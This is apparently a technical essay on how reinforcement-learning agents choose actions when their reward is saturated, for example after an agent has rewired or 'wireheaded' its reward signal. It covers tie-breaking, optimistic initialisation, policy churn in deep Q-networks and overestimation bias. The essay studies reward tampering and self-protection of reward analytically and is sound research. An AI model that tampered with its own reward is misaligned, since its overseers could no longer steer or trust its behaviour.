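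Assuming independent errors is probably too pessimistic for a neural network, since the estimates for different actions usually share most of the network. If two estimates are too high by the same amount, their order doesn't change. With a correlation of 0.99 between the errors, the standard deviation of their difference is a tenth of what it would be if they were independent, and so is the peak loss.

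At $g = 0$, however, neither shared errors nor better training makes the choice more predictable. For any $\sigma$ above zero and any correlation below 1, each action has a 50% chance of having the higher estimate. The randomness comes from which errors the network happens to have when training ends. After that, the errors are fixed, and a greedy agent makes the same choice each time it returns to the same state.

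### What a bound on lost reward leaves open

All of these theorems compare an agent's return with the best return available. When every action is equally good, every policy gets the best return, so the theorems are no evidence about whether a saturated agent would go idle or stay busy.

Even when actions are not exactly tied, a small loss of return can accompany a large difference in behaviour. Singh and Yee warn about tasks in which the only objective is to reach a goal. If the goal gives a reward of 1 and is 50 steps away, then at $\gamma = 0.9$ heading for it has a value of only about 0.005. An agent that never arrives fails the task completely, yet its loss as measured by the bound is almost zero.

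The theorems are more informative about a saturated agent that can still lose its reward. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a robot at the top of the staircase can stay put, which is worth 100, or roll forward and be wrecked, which is worth at most 1. It would roll forward only if its value estimates were off by nearly 50. Avoiding smaller threats requires much better estimates. A one-off risk of 1 in 10,000 of losing all later reward creates a gap of about 0.01, so the agent is certain to avoid it only if its errors stay below about 0.005, on values near 100. An agent with ordinary estimation errors might therefore guard its reward against large dangers but be nearly indifferent to small ones. Ignoring one such risk would lose it little, but the losses could add up if it met them often.

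### When a ceiling hides the gap

The theorems define error relative to the true values, so a tie created by a value ceiling doesn't count as a true tie. Suppose two actions earn 1 and 0.1 and lead back to the same state, with $\gamma = 0.99$ and a ceiling of 10 on the estimates. Their true values are 100 and 99.1, but both estimates are 10. The largest error is 90, so Singh and Yee's bound permits a loss of $2 \times 90/0.01 = 18{,}000$. This is 180 times the highest possible return, so the bound guarantees nothing here.

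A large error is not necessarily harmful. If both estimates were too low by exactly 90, they would be 10 and 9.1, and the agent would still choose correctly. But the ceiling lowers the better action's estimate by 90 and the other's by 89.1, which removes the 0.9 gap between them. If the agent then chose at random, it would lose 0.45 per step on average, or 45 in total. If it settled on the worse action, it would lose 90.

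The ceiling also removes the protection that a large gap normally gives. In the Gaussian example, the expected loss never exceeds $0.24\sigma$ because the agent rarely picks the wrong action when the gap is large. When the ceiling has made both targets equal, the estimates differ only by their leftover errors, and the chance of a wrong choice is 50% however large the true gap is. The expected loss is then $g/2$, which grows with $g$. For the agent that faces a certain shutdown after eleven more rewards, the true gap is about 89.5 and the expected loss is about 45. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and no ceiling, its expected loss on a single choice would be at most 0.024.

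An agent can't tell from its estimates which kind of tie it has, because both kinds make the estimates equal. A better test is whether the ceiling is below the return from earning the maximum reward forever. If it is, the actions' true values may differ.

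## What picks the action when the values are equal?

When a neural network estimates the values, its errors nearly always put one action slightly ahead. An agent that keeps its estimates in a table, with one number for each action in each state, can have exact ties. It usually starts with ties because programmers tend to fill the whole table with the same number. The agent then needs a tie-breaking rule to choose among the tied actions. Depending on the rule, it might stand still or move at random. A single update can break a tie, so the rule may matter only once.

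### Tie-breaking rules

The simplest rule takes whichever tied action comes first in the agent's list. Programmers often adopt it without deciding to, because they find the greedy action with a library function, argmax. PyTorch's *torch.argmax* returns the index of the first maximum. NumPy's and TensorFlow's versions do the same, although another TensorFlow function does not guarantee which tied index it returns. If the warehouse robot's list reads "carry, wait", a tie makes it carry, and reversing the list would make it wait.

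The default can also change between software versions. In the forum thread *Why dose tensor.argmax return last index of maximum values?*, a PyTorch user on version 1.6 reported that `argmax` on four zeros returned the last index instead of the first. Another user recalled that version 1.7 had fixed this.

In Atari games, a common test for these agents, the first action is to do nothing. ALE's *Environment Specifications*, which describe a widely used software interface to the games, assign index 0 to NOOP (no operation). Most games offer only some of the 18 actions by default, according to ALE's *Environments*, but Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation* also puts NOOP first in the reduced sets for Pong and Breakout. An agent that has exactly tied values and picks the first action would therefore leave the joystick alone because of how the actions are numbered. If it picked the last of all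 18 actions instead, it would push the joystick down and left and keep firing.

Another common rule picks at random. *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the usual approach in Q-learning. *Suppressing Overestimation in Q-Learning through Adversarial Behaviors* (2023) breaks ties randomly to encourage exploration. If all 18 Atari actions were tied, an agent using this rule would do nothing on about 6% of steps. Theoretical work often leaves the choice open. For example, *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) assumes only that the agent breaks ties by some fixed method.

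Two further rules add randomness even when the values differ. An ε-greedy agent takes the greedy action most of the time, but with a small probability ε it picks uniformly from all the actions. A softmax agent picks each action with a probability proportional to $e^{Q(a)/\tau}$, where the temperature $\tau$ sets how large a difference has to be to matter. The table gives the share of choices that go to the first of two actions, with ε = 0.1 and $\tau = 1$:

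| Rule | Exact tie | First action ahead by 0.1 | First action ahead by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, first index | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Greedy, random ties | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| ε-greedy, random ties | 50% | 95% | 95% |
| Softmax | 50% | 52% | 73% |

Greedy and ε-greedy agents respond to the order of the values and ignore the size of the gap. If they break ties at random, they switch abruptly from choosing evenly among the tied actions to strongly preferring one as soon as its value is ahead by any amount. A softmax agent's preferences change gradually with the gap, so it treats a near-tie almost like a tie.

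Some agents rarely need a tie-breaking rule. In posterior sampling, the agent keeps a probability distribution over possible action values, draws one set of values from it and acts greedily on that set for a while. *Bayesian learning of the optimal action-value function in a Markov decision process* (2025) notes that a rule is needed only if the distribution gives positive probability to value functions with exact ties.

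### Starting from zero

A small example shows how learning affects ties. Suppose there is one state and two actions, A and B. Both earn a reward of 1 and lead back to the same state, so at $\gamma = 0.99$ both are worth exactly 100. After each step, the agent moves its estimate for the action it took a tenth of the way towards the target:

$$Q(a) \leftarrow Q(a) + 0.1\,\big(1 + 0.99 \max_{a'} Q(a') - Q(a)\big)$$

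The other action's estimate stays the same.

Suppose both estimates start at 0 and the agent is purely greedy. The first choice is a tie, and the tie-breaking rule picks A, say. A's estimate rises to 0.1 while B's stays at 0, so the agent takes A again, which raises its estimate further. After $n$ steps,

$$Q(A) = 100\,(1 - 0.999^n)$$

The chosen action's estimate passes 50 after 693 steps and 99 after about 4,600, while B's stays at 0 because the agent never tries B. The true gap between the actions is zero throughout, but the learned gap grows towards 100. The agent uses its tie-breaking rule once, to choose the first action, and then repeats that action forever.

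Rashid, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation*, use almost the same example, with one action earning 0.1 and the other earning 1, to show how this can go wrong. A greedy agent that starts from zero repeats whichever action it tries first, so it may keep earning 0.1. Rashid and colleagues call a start at zero pessimistic when rewards are never negative, because zero is then the lowest possible value. Extra reward for trying unfamiliar things makes the problem worse, since it raises only the estimate of the action the agent has already tried.

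### Starting too high

Now suppose both estimates start at 200, twice the true value. Taking A gives a target of $1 + 0.99 \times 200 = 199$, so A's estimate falls to 199.9. B's estimate is now higher, so the agent takes B, whose estimate also falls to 199.9. The actions are tied again, and the cycle repeats. With a first-index rule, the agent alternates between A and B. With random tie-breaking, it takes each action once in every pair of steps, in random order.

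Each time the agent tries an action, the amount by which that action's estimate exceeds the true value of 100 shrinks by 0.1%. Both estimates come within 1 of the true value after about 9,200 steps, and the learned gap between them never exceeds 0.1. With the same constant reward, the agent repeats one action when its estimates start at 0 and divides its time equally between the two when they start at 200.

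In optimistic initialisation, researchers deliberately set high starting values to make agents explore. *Optimistic Temporal Difference Learning for 2048* (2021), which applies the method to a sliding-tile game, explains that each visit tends to lower an estimate, so the agent chooses less familiar actions next, even if it always acts greedily. The drawback is slower training. *The many faces of optimism* (2008) likewise warns that estimates that start too high take a long time to correct.

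Even-Dar and Mansour, in *Convergence of Optimistic and Incremental Q-Learning*, proved that a greedy agent with high enough starting values ends up with a nearly optimal policy. Let $V_{max}$ be the highest possible return. They choose a number of tries $T$ and set the starting value at

$$Q_0 = \frac{V_{max}}{\prod_{i=1}^{T}(1-\alpha_i)}$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the step size on the $i$th try. An action's estimate then stays at or above $V_{max}$ through its first $T$ tries, even if every reward is zero. The agent can't write off an action before it has tried it often enough to judge it.

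At a constant step size of 0.1, a starting value of 200 meets this condition for six tries of each action. Fifty tries would require a starting value of about 19,400. The condition is conservative because it covers the worst possible rewards. When the reward is always 1, any starting value above 100 makes the agent alternate. Once the agent is saturated, every policy is optimal, so the theorem doesn't determine how it behaves.

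In exact arithmetic the alternation would never end, but on a computer it stops when the estimates get so close to 100 that the updates are too small to change the stored numbers. With 32-bit numbers, this happens after roughly 20,000 steps, when the estimates are about 0.004 above 100. The two estimates then stay equal. From that point on, an agent with a first-index rule always takes A, and one that breaks ties randomly picks between the two actions at random on every step.

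### Starting at exactly the right value

If both estimates start at 100, every target is $1 + 0.99 \times 100 = 100$, so learning changes nothing and the tie-breaking rule determines every choice. No other starting value keeps the estimates tied indefinitely.

*Successor-Predecessor Intrinsic Exploration* (2023) used such a start for some of its agents, setting every value estimate to $1/(1-\gamma)$, the value of receiving a reward of 1 forever. The estimates were meant to be optimistic, and the agents explored simple grid worlds better with them than with estimates that started at zero. If the reward had always been 1, the same starting estimates would have left the actions permanently tied.

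| Starting value of both actions | Greedy, first index | Greedy, random ties |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Repeats the first action | Draws an action once, then repeats it |
| 100 | Repeats the first action | Draws afresh at every step |
| 200 | Alternates | Takes both actions in every pair of steps, in random order |

Suppose the estimates start unequal, with A at 150 and B at 120. The agent takes A for about 920 steps, until A's estimate has fallen to 120, and then starts to alternate. If B had started at 90, the agent would never have tried it, because A's estimate never falls below 100. In general, when at least one action starts at 100 or higher, a greedy agent never tries an action that starts below 100.

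### A test of tie-breaking rules

Vamplew and colleagues directly compared tie-breaking rules. In their experiments, each reward was a list of three numbers, one for each objective. The utility of the total reward was twice its first number minus the product of the other two.

The agent first chose between two branches. On one branch, two actions gave totals of (7, −1, −5) and (7, −5, −1), each with a utility of 9. The best result on the other branch was (8, −3, −3), with a utility of 7. The agent should therefore have taken the branch with the tie, where both actions were equally good.

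Random tie-breaking could lead the agent to the wrong branch. If it switched between the tied actions, its estimate for the branch containing them drifted towards their average, (7, −3, −3), which has a utility of only 5, so the other branch looked better. A fixed rule avoids this by always choosing the same tied action.

Vamplew and colleagues ran 100 trials of 500 episodes for each combination of learning settings, with optimistic starting values. An agent that favoured the lower-numbered action ended on the worse branch in 1,493 fewer trials than one that broke ties randomly, a difference of almost 30% of all trials. One that favoured the higher-numbered action did so in 1,385 fewer. When these agents found the better branch, each mostly settled on whichever of two equally good policies used the action its rule favoured.

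The failure can't occur with an ordinary single reward, because the average of two equal values is the same value. Breaking ties at random changes what a saturated agent does but doesn't lower its expected reward.

Vamplew and colleagues also made one of the tied actions slightly worse by subtracting 0.0001 from its first number. This lowered its utility by 0.0002, on a scale where the best result was 9. Tie-breaking had caused serious trouble when the actions were exactly tied, but with this small difference the agent settled on the best policy in almost all trials, even with random tie-breaking and whatever the learning settings.

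### Adding exploration

In the single-state example, ε-greedy exploration ensures that the agent keeps trying both actions. Suppose both estimates start at 0, ε is 0.1 and the agent tries A first. It then takes A on 95% of steps and B on 5%. When it tries B, the target includes A's high estimate, because both actions lead to the same state. B's estimate therefore catches up quickly. The table gives the average estimates for runs in which A stays ahead:

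| Steps | Greedy: A | Greedy: B | ε-greedy: A | ε-greedy: B | ε-greedy: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 33.0 | 0 | 31.6 | 19.4 | 12.2 |
| 1,000 | 63.2 | 0 | 61.3 | 52.9 | 8.4 |
| 5,000 | 99.3 | 0 | 99.1 | 98.9 | 0.19 |
| 10,000 | 100.0 | 0 | 99.99 | 99.99 | 0.002 |

The gap between the two learned estimates grows for about 400 steps and then shrinks almost to nothing, but A usually keeps its lead. Early on, each try adds about 0.1 to an estimate, so B overtakes only if the agent explores it as many times as it has taken A. This is most likely on the second step, when a single try of B is enough. The probability that B ever overtakes is about 5%. By step 400, B would need almost thirty tries in a row to pass A. The order might still change at the end, when the differences are close to rounding error.

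The agent takes A on 95% of steps even as the gap between its value estimates shrinks from 12 to 0.002. At a gap of 0.002, a softmax agent with temperature 1 would take the two actions almost equally often.

Even-Dar and Mansour's incremental Q-learning chooses actions without randomness. It gives each action a bonus that grows every time the agent passes it over and returns to zero when the agent takes it. They compare it with ε-greedy selection, which tries an inferior action about once in every $1/\varepsilon$ visits to a state. Their rule tries it about once in every $g/\varepsilon$ visits, where $g$ is the gap between its value and the best action's. At ε = 0.1, an action that is worse by 1 is tried about every ten visits. Two tied actions alternate, whatever their starting values.

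In one experiment, the two methods behaved similarly over ten runs on a random problem with 50 states and two actions in each. Two agents that earn about the same reward on an ordinary task could therefore behave differently once their reward is stuck at one value.

### An action that interrupts the reward

Suppose the agent also has the action that jogs the wire, which loses the agent one reward and has a true value of 99. If the agent estimates all three actions at 100, it can't yet distinguish this one from the other two.

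When the agent jogs the wire, the target is $0 + 0.99 \times 100 = 99$, and the estimate moves a tenth of the way there, from 100 to 99.9. A greedy agent avoids the action from then on, so the learned gap stays at 0.1, a tenth of the true gap. If the agent breaks ties randomly, it first jogs the wire on the third step on average. With a first-index rule, it never does unless that action is first in the list.

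Agents that explore get better estimates but lose more reward. An ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 jogs the wire about once every 30 steps. After 22 tries its estimate is within 0.1 of the correct value, but it keeps jogging the wire at the same rate. Even with perfect estimates, a softmax agent would jog the wire on about 16% of steps at temperature 1, but only about once in 44,000 steps at temperature 0.1.

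A greedy agent with optimistic estimates interrupts itself far more often. If all three estimates start at 200, each jog of the wire at first lowers that action's estimate by 0.2, while each of the other actions lowers its own by 0.1. The agent therefore starts out jogging the wire half as often as it takes either of the others. It jogs the wire less often as the estimates fall, but by the time they reach 100 it has interrupted its own reward about 690 times, compared with at most once for an agent that starts at exactly 100.

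#### Interruptions the agent didn't cause

A table of action values doesn't record whether an action caused an interruption or only coincided with it. Suppose an agent has two actions, A and B, both with estimated values of 100, and it has been repeating A because it breaks ties by taking the first action listed. If a loose connection drops the reward for one step, A's estimate falls to 99.9 and the agent switches to B permanently, although A had nothing to do with the fault.

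If the connection fails again, B's estimate also falls to 99.9 and the agent returns to A. From then on, every isolated fault makes it change actions. It would repeat one action for long stretches and then switch abruptly, even though the actions are equally good throughout. This is one way a saturated agent could drift.

#### Losses that the agent can't learn from

Permanent losses are harder to learn about. Suppose B still gives a reward of 1 but has a 1% chance of ending the reward for good, so its true value is 99.01. Until that happens, the target each time the agent takes B is $1 + 0.99 \times 100 = 100$, so the estimate stays at 100, B remains tied with A, and the agent has no evidence of the danger.

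An agent that breaks the tie randomly would lose its reward after 200 steps on average. An agent that picks whichever tied action is listed first would never lose it if A came first, but would lose it after 100 steps on average if B came first. If the agent could restart after the loss, as it can in a simulation, its estimate for B would be 90.1, and a greedy agent would avoid B.

This limits the argument that a wireheaded agent would protect its reward. Ring and Orseau's idealised agent keeps its code intact because it can predict the consequences of losing it. An agent that learns action values only from its own experience can't make that prediction. It would avoid a danger only if its earlier value estimates reflected that danger, for instance because it had learned about it in training.

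### What the agent learned before

When an agent takes control of its reward, it starts with the value estimates it learned while it still had to earn that reward, and those estimates determine what it does next.

At $\gamma = 0.9$, the warehouse robot had learned values of 10 for carrying and 9.2 for waiting. After it rewires its reward, the target for carrying is still 10, so that estimate doesn't change. A greedy robot never waits, so it never learns that waiting is now just as good. It keeps carrying boxes because of the outdated 0.8 gap between its estimates.

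With ε = 0.1 and a step size of 0.1, the robot waits about once every 20 steps, and each wait closes a tenth of the remaining gap between the two values. After 400 steps the gap is about 0.1. The value of carrying stays at 10 while the value of waiting approaches 10 from below, so the robot still chooses carrying in 95% of steps. It would become idle only if it had already favoured waiting.

If the reward signal breaks and is stuck at 0, both actions are again equally good, but the robot's old estimates are far too high. Each try of carrying lowers the estimate for carrying by 1%, and after nine tries it is below 9.2, the estimate for waiting. The robot waits on the tenth step and then alternates between the two. In this example, the agent keeps switching actions when its reward is stuck at 0, but settles on one action when its reward is stuck at the maximum.

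The same pattern holds for other estimates in a single-state problem. When the reward becomes stuck at the maximum, previously accurate estimates are either correct or too low. If they are too low, repeating an action only strengthens the agent's preference for it. When the reward becomes stuck at a lower level, the old estimates may be too high, in which case the agent alternates between actions.

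*Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2022) gives a related example in which initial value estimates of zero are pessimistic under one reward function and optimistic under a reshaped version of it. The experience an ε-greedy agent needs grows exponentially with the length of the task under the first reward function, but only polynomially under the second.

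Overestimated values could make a wireheaded agent less predictable. Vamplew and colleagues note that Q-learning tends to overestimate values when it uses function approximation, such as a neural network. If several actions have estimates above the maximum possible value, the agent will alternate among them until it corrects them.

Most problems also have more than one state, and an action's target depends on the estimates for the state it leads to. If the agent enters a state where its estimates are still low, it lowers its estimate for the action that led there and may change its choice several times before the estimates settle.

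Rewiring the reward may put the agent in a state it has never visited, where all the value estimates are still at their starting value. If that value is zero, the tie-breaking rule picks the first action, and if that action leaves the agent in the same state, a greedy agent repeats it. An agent that had always been active could then stop permanently because "wait" came first in its list of actions.

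## What do deep Q-networks do where actions are equally good?

When an agent stores its values in a table, each update changes one value and doesn't affect its choices in other states. A deep Q-network calculates all its values from one shared set of adjustable weights. Each update changes those weights to correct the values for a small batch of past steps, which also slightly shifts the value of every action in every state. If two actions are nearly tied, a slight shift can change which has the higher value, so the greedy action can keep changing for as long as the network learns.

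### How often the greedy action changes

Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, measured how often a single update changes an agent's greedy action, the one it estimates to be most valuable. They tested two agents on 15 Atari games. Double DQN is a version of DQN designed to reduce overestimated values, and R2D2 is a larger agent with a memory of earlier frames that plays 192 copies of a game in parallel. In batches of states from each agent's stored experience, one update changed the greedy action in about 9% of states for Double DQN and about 6% for R2D2.

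Schaul and colleagues use the term "policy churn" for rapid change in an agent's greedy action, the one it currently values most. They asked more than 50 practitioners, including three of DQN's inventors, how many updates it takes for the greedy action to change in 10% of states. The median guess was 1,000, but the measured number was about one. DQN makes about ten million updates in a training run, so at that rate the greedy action in an average state changes a million times.

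Many of these changes in the greedy action reverse earlier ones. When Schaul and colleagues compared R2D2's policies from points further apart in training, the share of states with a different greedy action rose quickly and then levelled off, usually between 20% and 60%. After 100 updates, the policy differed from the original only a little more than it had after 20. If the greedy action were drawn at random from R2D2's 18 actions, the share would be about 94%. Schaul and colleagues think this churn affects only some states.

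How the churn looks to an observer depends on how often the agent refreshes the weights it acts with. Double DQN refreshes them every four decisions, about a quarter of a second of play. R2D2's actors keep the same weights for 400 decisions, or about 27 seconds, while the learner makes roughly 60 updates. An R2D2 agent would therefore follow one policy for that long, then switch to another that differs in a substantial share of states.

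### Ties and late changes

The greedy action kept changing after the agents had stopped improving. On Pong, where the final policy was arguably optimal, each update still changed the greedy action in about 5% of states. At that rate, the average state's greedy action changed every 20 updates, or about every five seconds of play. Since the score stayed flat, most of these changes must have been harmless.

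Schaul and colleagues looked at where such changes occur in Catch, a small game in which the player moves a paddle to catch a falling ball. Catch has few enough states that they could calculate the exact value of every action. In most states the best actions tie, because the paddle still has time to reach the ball whatever it does next. In the few critical states, a wrong move means a miss.

In 1,000 training runs of a small DQN-like agent, the greedy action kept changing well after the agent had learned to play perfectly. These changes were concentrated in states where the two best actions were equally good, and they became less and less frequent in critical states, where the choice of action matters. The greedy action also changed more often in states that the agent updated more often, so the size of the gap in value between actions is not the only influence.

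In Catch, how ties are broken can also matter a lot. In one variant, Schaul and colleagues trained networks to copy the optimal policy. When that policy broke ties at random, the networks' greedy actions kept changing at a high rate after convergence, but they changed little when it used a deterministic rule. The random rule kept giving the network conflicting targets in states where several actions were equally good.

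#### Equal value and equal effect

Schaul and colleagues recorded which actions replaced which and found that most churn was not between redundant actions, though the results from Catch might suggest it would be. Redundant actions have different names but do the same thing. In Pong, for example, only up, down and doing nothing matter, so most of the 18 joystick actions duplicate others. Schaul and colleagues then gave R2D2 three copies of every action, 54 in all, without marking them as copies, and the switches still didn't concentrate among the copies.

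This is consistent with the Catch result, because the record of switches tests whether actions have the same effect, while the Catch analysis tests whether they have the same value. Two actions can have different effects but the same value, as when the paddle moves left or right while the ball is far above it.

A saturated agent can value very different actions equally. The warehouse robot's rewired reward, for example, makes carrying a box and waiting equally valuable. An observer would plainly see churn between those two actions, but would see no change in behaviour if churn only swapped duplicate actions.

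### What drives the churn

Churn stayed high when Schaul and colleagues removed two plausible causes of it. One is that the agent's training data changes as its behaviour changes, and the other is that its targets change as its estimates change. The researchers trained Double DQN normally for 50 million frames and then altered the setup. In one test, a frozen copy of the agent generated all further data. In another, they also replaced the bootstrapped targets with the returns that the frozen agent had received.

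The one large drop in churn came from freezing every layer of the network except the last. The last layer can then only reweight a fixed set of features, so each update has a simpler and more limited effect on other states. Unfreezing even one more layer brought much of the churn back.

Schaul and colleagues hypothesize that churn probably requires both a deep network, in which each update can affect all states and actions, and a noisy learning process. The noise can come from small batches, large learning rates, variable targets or uneven data. The hypothesis fits their finding that churn in Catch fell after convergence when they reduced the learning rate tenfold during training. In a preliminary test with an actor-critic agent, which learns a policy alongside its value estimates, policy change fell to zero as the learning rate did.

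#### A bandit that switches at every update

Churn can also occur without a network. Schaul and colleagues describe a two-armed bandit, a problem with one state and two actions, in which the learner takes turns updating its estimates of the two actions' values. The estimates start close together and far below the true values, which are nearly identical.

Suppose actions A and B both give a reward of 1 and there is no future reward. A's estimate starts at 0 and B's at 0.01, and each update moves one estimate a tenth of the way to 1. If the updates alternate, the first raises A to 0.1, the second raises B to 0.109, and the third raises A to 0.19. The greedy action switches at every update, about 88 times by the time both estimates reach 0.99. If each update moves an estimate only a thousandth of the way, and B's estimate starts closer to A's, the greedy action switches about 9,200 times.

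The example depends on updating both actions in turn. A purely greedy table-based agent whose estimates start at zero updates only the action it takes, so it repeats that action. But a deep Q-network usually learns from stored experience containing many different actions, so it can update actions it would not currently choose. If its reward became stuck at the maximum while its estimates were still low, it might switch actions often as the estimates rose. In the bandit, this effect fades once both estimates reach the true value.

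### Training networks to churn less

Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, derived an approximate formula for how an update on one state and action changes the value of another:

$$\Delta Q(\bar s,\bar a) \approx \alpha\, k(\bar s,\bar a; s,a)\,\delta(s,a)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\delta$ is the temporal-difference (TD) error, the target minus the current estimate. The kernel $k$ measures how strongly the two values depend on the same weights. It is zero between different entries of a table but usually nonzero in a network, so correcting an error about one action also changes the values of others. Tang and Berseth argue that these effects compound, because the altered values are used in later targets and action choices.

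Tang and Berseth's remedy, CHAIN, takes a second batch of experience at each update and penalises the network for predictions on it that differ from those of its previous version. On MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, Double DQN with this penalty learned faster and scored higher. On Breakout, where they report churn, the penalty substantially reduced both how much the values changed and the share of greedy actions that changed.

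Schaul and colleagues had found that churn can help, because an agent tries more things when its greedy action keeps changing. On many games, Double DQN learned well even when they removed its random exploratory moves after the first 2% of training. The two findings are compatible if agents churn far more than exploration requires. To test this, Schaul and colleagues had Double DQN act with a separate copy of the network. Refreshing the copy only about once every 1,000 updates kept most of the exploration benefit.

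In *Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Churn*, Tang, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) found that churn gets worse as a network loses plasticity, the ability to learn new tasks. They trace both to a fall in the rank of the matrix of kernel values, which roughly means the network can adjust its outputs in fewer independent ways. Reducing churn helped prevent this. *Mitigating Plasticity Loss through Architectural Design in Continual Learning* instead proposes a network layer that blends a fixed pathway with a learnable one.

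When an agent takes control of its reward, its targets change abruptly, so it faces a new task. If it had already lost plasticity, it might adjust slowly and churn heavily in the meantime, though this is an extrapolation from experiments on ordinary changes of task. A penalty on churn would probably keep whichever action is ahead in the lead for longer, but it doesn't determine which of two tied actions the agent should take.

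### Overestimation is worst at a tie

Estimation errors can also make the agent overvalue a state where actions are tied. Suppose four actions are each worth exactly 100, and each estimate has an independent error that is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. The estimates are right on average, but the target for the previous step uses the highest of them. The highest of four such errors is, on average, four-fifths of the way from −1 to 1, or 0.6, so the agent's average value for the state is 100.6.

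van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, prove that with $m$ tied actions the average excess is $(m-1)/(m+1)$. They credit the original finding to Thrun and Schwartz, who showed in 1993 that errors between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ raise a target by up to $\gamma\varepsilon(m-1)/(m+1)$. The errors do not have to be independent. If the estimates for four tied actions average exactly 100 but have a root-mean-square error of 1, a second theorem by van Hasselt and colleagues implies that the highest is at least 0.58 too high.

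Bootstrapping passes the excess on. If every state has the same number of tied actions and errors of the same size keep arising, the average estimate settles at a level where its bias $B$ satisfies $B = \gamma(B + b)$, with $b$ the excess from taking the maximum once. This gives $B = \gamma b/(1-\gamma)$:

| Tied actions | Excess from one maximum | Bias after repeated bootstrapping, $\gamma = 0.9$ | Bias after repeated bootstrapping, $\gamma = 0.99$ |
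|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 3.0 | 33 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 5.4 | 59 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 7.4 | 81 |
| 18 | 0.89 | 8.1 | 89 |

With four actions and $\gamma = 0.99$, the values would settle near 159 instead of 100. This is close to a worst case, because a network's errors for different actions are usually correlated and tend to shrink as it learns. Capping the targets at 100, the highest possible return, would also prevent the overestimate.

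Overestimation is smaller if one action is clearly better than the others. If its true value is more than 2 above theirs, errors between −1 and 1 can't change the order, so the maximum is always that action's estimate, which is right on average. No action has such a lead for a saturated agent, so it is especially prone to overestimation.

#### Overestimation without noise

van Hasselt and colleagues show that the bias doesn't require random rewards. In one example, ten actions have the same true value in every state, and that value varies smoothly from state to state. For each action, they fitted a polynomial curve to exact samples of this value, leaving out a different pair of neighbouring states each time. The ten curves should have been identical, but they differed because of the missing samples, and the highest of them lay above the true value almost everywhere. A more flexible curve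 matched its samples perfectly and produced larger overestimates in between.

DQN also overestimated its returns in all 49 Atari games that van Hasselt and colleagues tested. On Asterix and Wizard of Wor, its scores dropped as its estimates rose sharply.

Their remedy, Double DQN, uses one network to select the best next action and an older copy of that network to evaluate it. If the two networks' errors were independent, the older copy's estimate of the chosen action would be right on average, and the bias at a tie would vanish. But the copy was recently the same network, so its errors are similar. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) found that Double DQN still overestimates in 56 of 57 Atari games, all except Montezuma's Revenge. They trained two value functions that evaluate each other's choices, which reduced overestimation in 42 of the 57 games. Giving each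 function its own network reduced it further, often to the point of underestimation.

#### A false preference between equally good states

Overestimating every value by the same amount would not affect the agent's choices. But van Hasselt and colleagues point out that in practice the overestimate differs between states, so bootstrapping spreads wrong information about which states are better.

The robot near the staircase has three actions worth 100 at the shelf: carrying, waiting and rolling to the top of the stairs. At the top, only staying put is worth 100. If the value estimates have errors between −1 and 1, the highest estimate averages 100.5 at the shelf, where three actions tie, and 100 at the top of the stairs. After one round of bootstrapping, carrying therefore has a target of about 100.5 and rolling to the top has a target of 100.

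The robot now prefers to stay away from the stairs, even though it would lose no reward by going there if it stopped in time. In this example the false preference happens to look like caution. More generally, overestimation would make a saturated agent prefer states in which many actions are equally good. This follows from the arithmetic, but I know of no experiment that has tested it in a saturated agent.

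### What carries over to a constant reward

A saturated agent's reward is constant, unlike the rewards in the games these studies used. If the reward is always 1, no action can end the episode, and $\gamma$ is 0.99, then every return is 100, without the random variation of returns in an ordinary game. If every estimate were also exactly 100, every TD error would be zero and, by Tang and Berseth's formula, there would be no churn.

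A real network never gets every value exactly right, and its remaining errors enter its targets and keep the process going, though perhaps weakly. If every value is 0.6 too high and the discount factor is 0.99, every target is 0.594 too high, so the TD error is only −0.006. An error shared by all the values therefore barely changes the weights. Errors that differ between states or actions produce larger TD errors relative to their size, and training tends to shrink them.

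An accident in Schaul and colleagues' experiments comes close to testing constant reward. In Freeway, the player scores by getting a chicken across a busy road. One of their three Double DQN runs learned to play well, but the other two collapsed to a score of zero, so the reward in those two was presumably 0 at nearly every step. The collapsed runs had much lower churn. This gives some support to the idea that constant reward reduces churn, but the evidence is only two runs of one game, and Schaul and colleagues did not investigate the cause.

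Pong provides weaker evidence in the same direction. Once Double DQN had converged and stopped making random exploratory moves, its churn eventually seemed to decay. Without random moves, the agent probably sees much the same situations, so its updates involve less new data. Churn might also decay in a saturated agent that stopped exploring.

#### Smaller updates, smaller gaps

Churn won't necessarily disappear under constant reward, because the updates and the gaps between the actions' estimated values both shrink. Whether an update reverses the order of two actions depends on its size relative to the gap. If two estimates differ by 0.1, an update that changes the difference by 0.001 won't reverse them, but it can if they differ by only 0.0005.

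The greedy action can still change when reward is constant, as long as the updates stay about as large as the gaps between the estimates. If training moved both estimates towards 100 at the same rate, the gap would shrink but the same action would stay ahead. Random batches and spillover between states could change which action is ahead.

#### Optimisers that magnify small gradients

The optimiser, the procedure that turns errors into changes to the weights, may keep the updates large. Plain gradient descent multiplies each gradient, the direction and size of the correction, by the learning rate, so a gradient a thousand times smaller gives a step a thousand times smaller. The two agents in the churn study, Double DQN and R2D2, used RMSProp and Adam respectively, which also divide by a running average of the gradient's recent size. If all gradients shrink, so does the divisor, and the step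 stays nearly the same.

A small constant in the divisor eventually stops this. R2D2 had a learning rate of 0.0002 and a constant of 0.000001. For a steady gradient, after Adam's averages have adjusted, the step sizes are:

| Gradient | Step with plain gradient descent | Step with Adam |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.000002 | 0.0002 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00000002 | 0.0002 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0000000002 | 0.0001 |
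| 0.00000001 | 0.000000000002 | 0.000002 |

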